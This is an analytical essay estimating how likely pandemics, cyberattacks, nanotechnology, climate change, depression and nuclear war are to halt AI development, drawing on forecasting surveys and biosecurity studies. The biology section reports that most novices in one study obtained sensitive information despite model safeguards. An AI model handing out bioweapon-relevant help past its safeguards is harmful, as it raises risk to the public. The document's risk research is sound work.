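Most people don't want to commit terrorism, the risk researcher David Manheim told Transformer, and the few who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Even a group with both can fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Its best-known attack, on Tokyo's subway in 1995, used the nerve gas sarin and killed 13 people, according to The Irish Times (2026).

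Governments have more skill but less reason to use biological weapons. Bridget Williams, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that many forecasters saw little strategic value in a weapon that nobody can aim and that might infect the attacker's own population. But Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War, and a state without nuclear weapons might want biological ones as a deterrent.

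Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker must also succeed at many difficult technical steps in a row. If there were seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole plan would work less than 1 percent of the time.

How much AI changes this depends on how many of the steps it helps with. If it raised the chance of success to 90 percent at two of the seven steps, the overall chance would rise only from 0.8 to 2.5 percent. If it raised all seven to 70 percent, the overall chance would be about 8 percent, ten times the original figure. The calculation assumes a single attempt, although a patient attacker could repeat a step that failed.

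Some biologists think people rely too much on these obstacles. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. That may well be true of a small attack, but causing a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is much harder.

### Whether AI helps people without training

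AI models do very well on written tests. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* described an exam on practical problems in virology. Virologists correctly answered 22.1 percent of the questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that later models scored between 55 and 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

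AI also helps beginners with this kind of work. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, although the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90 percent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

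*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial is useful because it tested laboratory work rather than the ability to answer questions. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus.

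Only five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), though chance could explain the gap. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

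The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five or ten times as successful at typical laboratory tasks. But its results are consistent with either no benefit or a doubling, and we can learn very little about the full sequence from nine successes in total. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might do much more with the same help.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already be out of date, unless the novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, which a better model would do little to fix.

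The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The median was 40 percent among virologists and 16 percent among superforecasters.

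The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the result. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), produced a higher figure. The median estimate from its 46 experts was a 0.3 percent annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5 percent if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models have since reached about that level, but the laboratory trial suggests that test scores overstate how much models help a novice. The lower estimate therefore fits the models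 of 2025 better, while the risk from newer models is much less certain.

Even the higher estimates mostly concern epidemics far too small to threaten civilization. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI enables many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. In this case, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or 0.02 percent of humanity.

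Better defenses could lower the risk. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures, including screening customers who order biological materials and watching for suspicious use of AI models. Some would take years to build, and several would lose their effect if the United States adopted them alone. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a serious biological incident involving AI was possible within a year.

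### Whether a pandemic would stop AI

A pandemic would damage no equipment, so its effect on AI would depend on what happened to the people. Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on research labor raised to the power 0.55, suggests that progress would slow by a smaller percentage than the workforce shrank. If a tenth of AI researchers died, progress would continue at about 94 percent of its earlier speed, and if half died, at about 68 percent.

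The formula holds only if the rest of society still works, and it might not. Covid-19 killed fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it infected, and most power plant workers, truck drivers and nurses kept going to work. Some of New York's grid operators lived at their control centers for weeks. If a disease killed a third of the people it infected, many workers might refuse to leave home, and power and food supplies could fail long before a tenth of the population had died.

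Such a breakdown would have to last for years to cause a halt. Epidemics come in waves, and drug companies had Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year. Survivors would also have strong reasons to develop AI, to design medicines and replace lost workers. A pandemic that killed 10 percent of humanity would therefore probably delay AI rather than halt it, unless several major governments collapsed.

An attack could also slow AI through politics, if investigators showed that a model had helped the attacker. But governments might respond by restricting what models can do in biology or banning the free release of powerful models, and companies could obey both rules and still build superhuman AI.

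### Cyberattacks on power and finance

Software can destroy machines. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it digital commands. A hostile government might do the same to many power plants and transformers at once, or corrupt the records that banks use to settle payments.

Real attacks have been much less destructive. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but operators restored it within hours, partly by working switches by hand. The NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017 and cost about $10 billion, according to a US government estimate. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London imagined a far worse attack on financial payment systems and estimated the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, which is less than 1 percent of what the world produces in that time.

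AI could change this record. Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in 2026 because of its hacking abilities, though defenders can use such models too. To black out a large country for a year, attackers would have to damage many transformers that take years to replace. Such a blackout might kill many people as water pumps and hospitals failed.

Even this would be unlikely to halt AI worldwide, because countries have separate grids with different equipment. The most likely result is a delay of weeks or months in one region. If the hackers also stole advanced models, they might speed up AI development elsewhere.

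### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Many people who wrote about future catastrophes around 2000 considered nanotechnology at least as dangerous as AI. This fear came largely from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler calculated that if a molecular machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, there would be 68 billion copies after ten hours. Within two days the copies would weigh more than the Earth, if they had enough material. This became known as the "gray goo" scenario.

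The danger seemed to be getting closer. President Clinton announced a large national nanotechnology program in January 2000, a few months before Joy's essay appeared. AI, by contrast, had disappointed its supporters for decades.

Scientists soon questioned the scenario. Robert Freitas argued in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) that replicators would give off heat as they rearranged molecules. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius, they would need about 20 months to consume all living things, and faster replicators would be easier to detect. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that machines could place atoms one by one, since their "fingers" would be too thick and sticky. Drexler replied that cells already build complex molecules with molecular machinery.

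Drexler himself came to see runaway machines as avoidable. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix explained that a molecular factory would not need small, free-moving machines that copy themselves, so somebody would have to build gray goo on purpose.

Joy expected the breakthrough around 2020, but no one had built an assembler by then, and most of what people now call nanotechnology is materials, coatings and tiny particles such as those that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Expert surveys reflect the change. When Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimate of the chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, the same as for superintelligent AI. A large forecasting tournament in 2022 left nanotechnology out of the human-caused dangers it compared.

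A similar fear has returned in biology. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and colleagues warned against creating bacteria from mirror images of the usual molecules, because immune systems might fail to recognize them. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. Runaway replicators of either kind could kill almost everyone and end AI development. But on most forecasts superhuman AI will arrive first, and it may make assemblers possible.

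### Climate change and economic depression

Climate change is well documented but probably too slow to cause a halt. The planet has warmed by about 1.4 degrees Celsius since the late nineteenth century and is now warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. The world will be about 0.2 degrees warmer if superhuman AI arrives in 7 years, and about 0.6 degrees warmer if it takes 24 years. Warming on that scale will kill people through heat, hunger and storms, but it is very unlikely to destroy industrial society.

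Technology may not solve climate change quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median prediction was 0.32 million tons, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

Extreme weather can interrupt computer production. In 2011, floods closed factories in Thailand, which made about 40 percent of the world's hard drives, and drive prices stayed high for more than a year. A similar disaster in Taiwan could delay AI, though so could other natural disasters. Climate change might do more harm indirectly, if droughts or migration made a war more likely.

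An economic depression is much more likely to come before superhuman AI. At the rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, about 0.5 percent a year, the chance is about 5 percent if the median time to superhuman AI is 7 years and 15 percent if it is 24 years. The estimate is rough, since the world has had only one depression on the scale of the 1930s in the past century.

That depression did not stop industrial research. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but the economic historian Alexander Field found that the number of research workers in manufacturing rose from about 6,300 in 1927 to 10,900 in 1933 and nearly 28,000 in 1940. Although AI companies need far more outside money than those laboratories did, a depression, like a financial crash over Taiwan, would probably end the building boom but not the research.

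### How forecasters rank the dangers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is still the best-known attempt to compare these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

The organizers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably no event in recorded history would count as a catastrophe, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests were spread over decades.

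According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9 and 1 percent. The next table separates the risks by cause, with superforecasters' medians from Rose Hadshar:

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts in that field |
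|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe but AI the most likely cause of extinction. Biology experts were much more worried about engineered pathogens than the superforecasters were. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams gives their median estimate for a catastrophe from these pathogens as 3 percent, and their estimate for extinction was a hundred times the superforecasters'. But only seven biology experts completed the final survey. The organizers also kept engineered pandemics out of the team discussions because they feared participants might share dangerous ideas.

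The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees even more sharply with the superforecasters. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 3.3 percent for engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent for nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord's estimates also cover disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from, though that hardly explains why he ranks the two risks in the opposite order.

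Months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody will know for decades who was right. The experts were also unusual in that about 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about human extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

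Such low probabilities are hard to estimate. When the organizers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody has measured by how much.

The institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk, so the results do not show which group to trust. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025.

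That mistake also affects the forecasts for other dangers, because attackers may get better tools sooner than the forecasters expected. The later surveys on biology account for AI's help, but they ask about outbreaks that kill 100,000 people. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 8,000 times as many deaths.

### Which pathway could stop AI

The odds depend heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If we spread the tournament's forecasts for an engineered catastrophe evenly over the years to 2100, the annual risk is about 0.01 percent for superforecasters and 0.04 percent for biology experts. The chance that such a catastrophe comes before superhuman AI is between 0.1 and 0.4 percent if the median for AI is 7 years, and between 0.4 and 1.3 percent if it is 24 years. An outbreak with 100,000 deaths, at 0.3 percent a year, has about a 3 percent chance of coming first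 with the 7-year median and 9 percent with the 24-year median. A deadly outbreak could therefore come first and have almost no effect on AI development.

The pathway most likely to kill many people need not be the one most likely to stop AI. A pandemic that killed 5 percent of humanity, about 410 million people, might set AI back less than a war that killed a thousandth as many but destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. Nuclear war is the most plausible cause of a halt because it could kill people, destroy equipment and end trade at the same time.

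The percentage ranges in the table below run from the results with a 7-year median for AI to those with a 24-year median, and the range for pandemics also covers both groups of forecasters. The rows without numbers are rough judgments because no good forecasts exist for them. Even the numbers deserve caution, and the forum post *Is it so much to ask* argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk looks reliable.

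| Pathway | Likelihood before superhuman AI | Severity | Effect on AI development | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity | About 1–4% | Hundreds of millions to billions of deaths | Probably a halt if it destroys several leading economies | Good on blast damage, disputed on nuclear winter, weak on likelihood |
| Engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | About 0.1–1.3% | At least 800 million deaths | Probably a delay, or a halt if major governments collapse | One good trial of AI's help to novices, weak on likelihood |
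| Cyberattack that disrupts power or finance for months | Low | Few deaths in most cases, many in a very long blackout | A delay of weeks or months, mostly in one region | Good for small attacks, weak for large ones |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Close to zero | Possibly extinction | A halt | Theory only |
| Climate change that wrecks industry | Close to zero | Many deaths over decades | Short delays from extreme weather | Strong on warming, weak on social collapse |
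| Severe economic depression | About 5–15% | Widespread poverty, fewer direct deaths | A delay of months or a few years | One comparable case in the past century |
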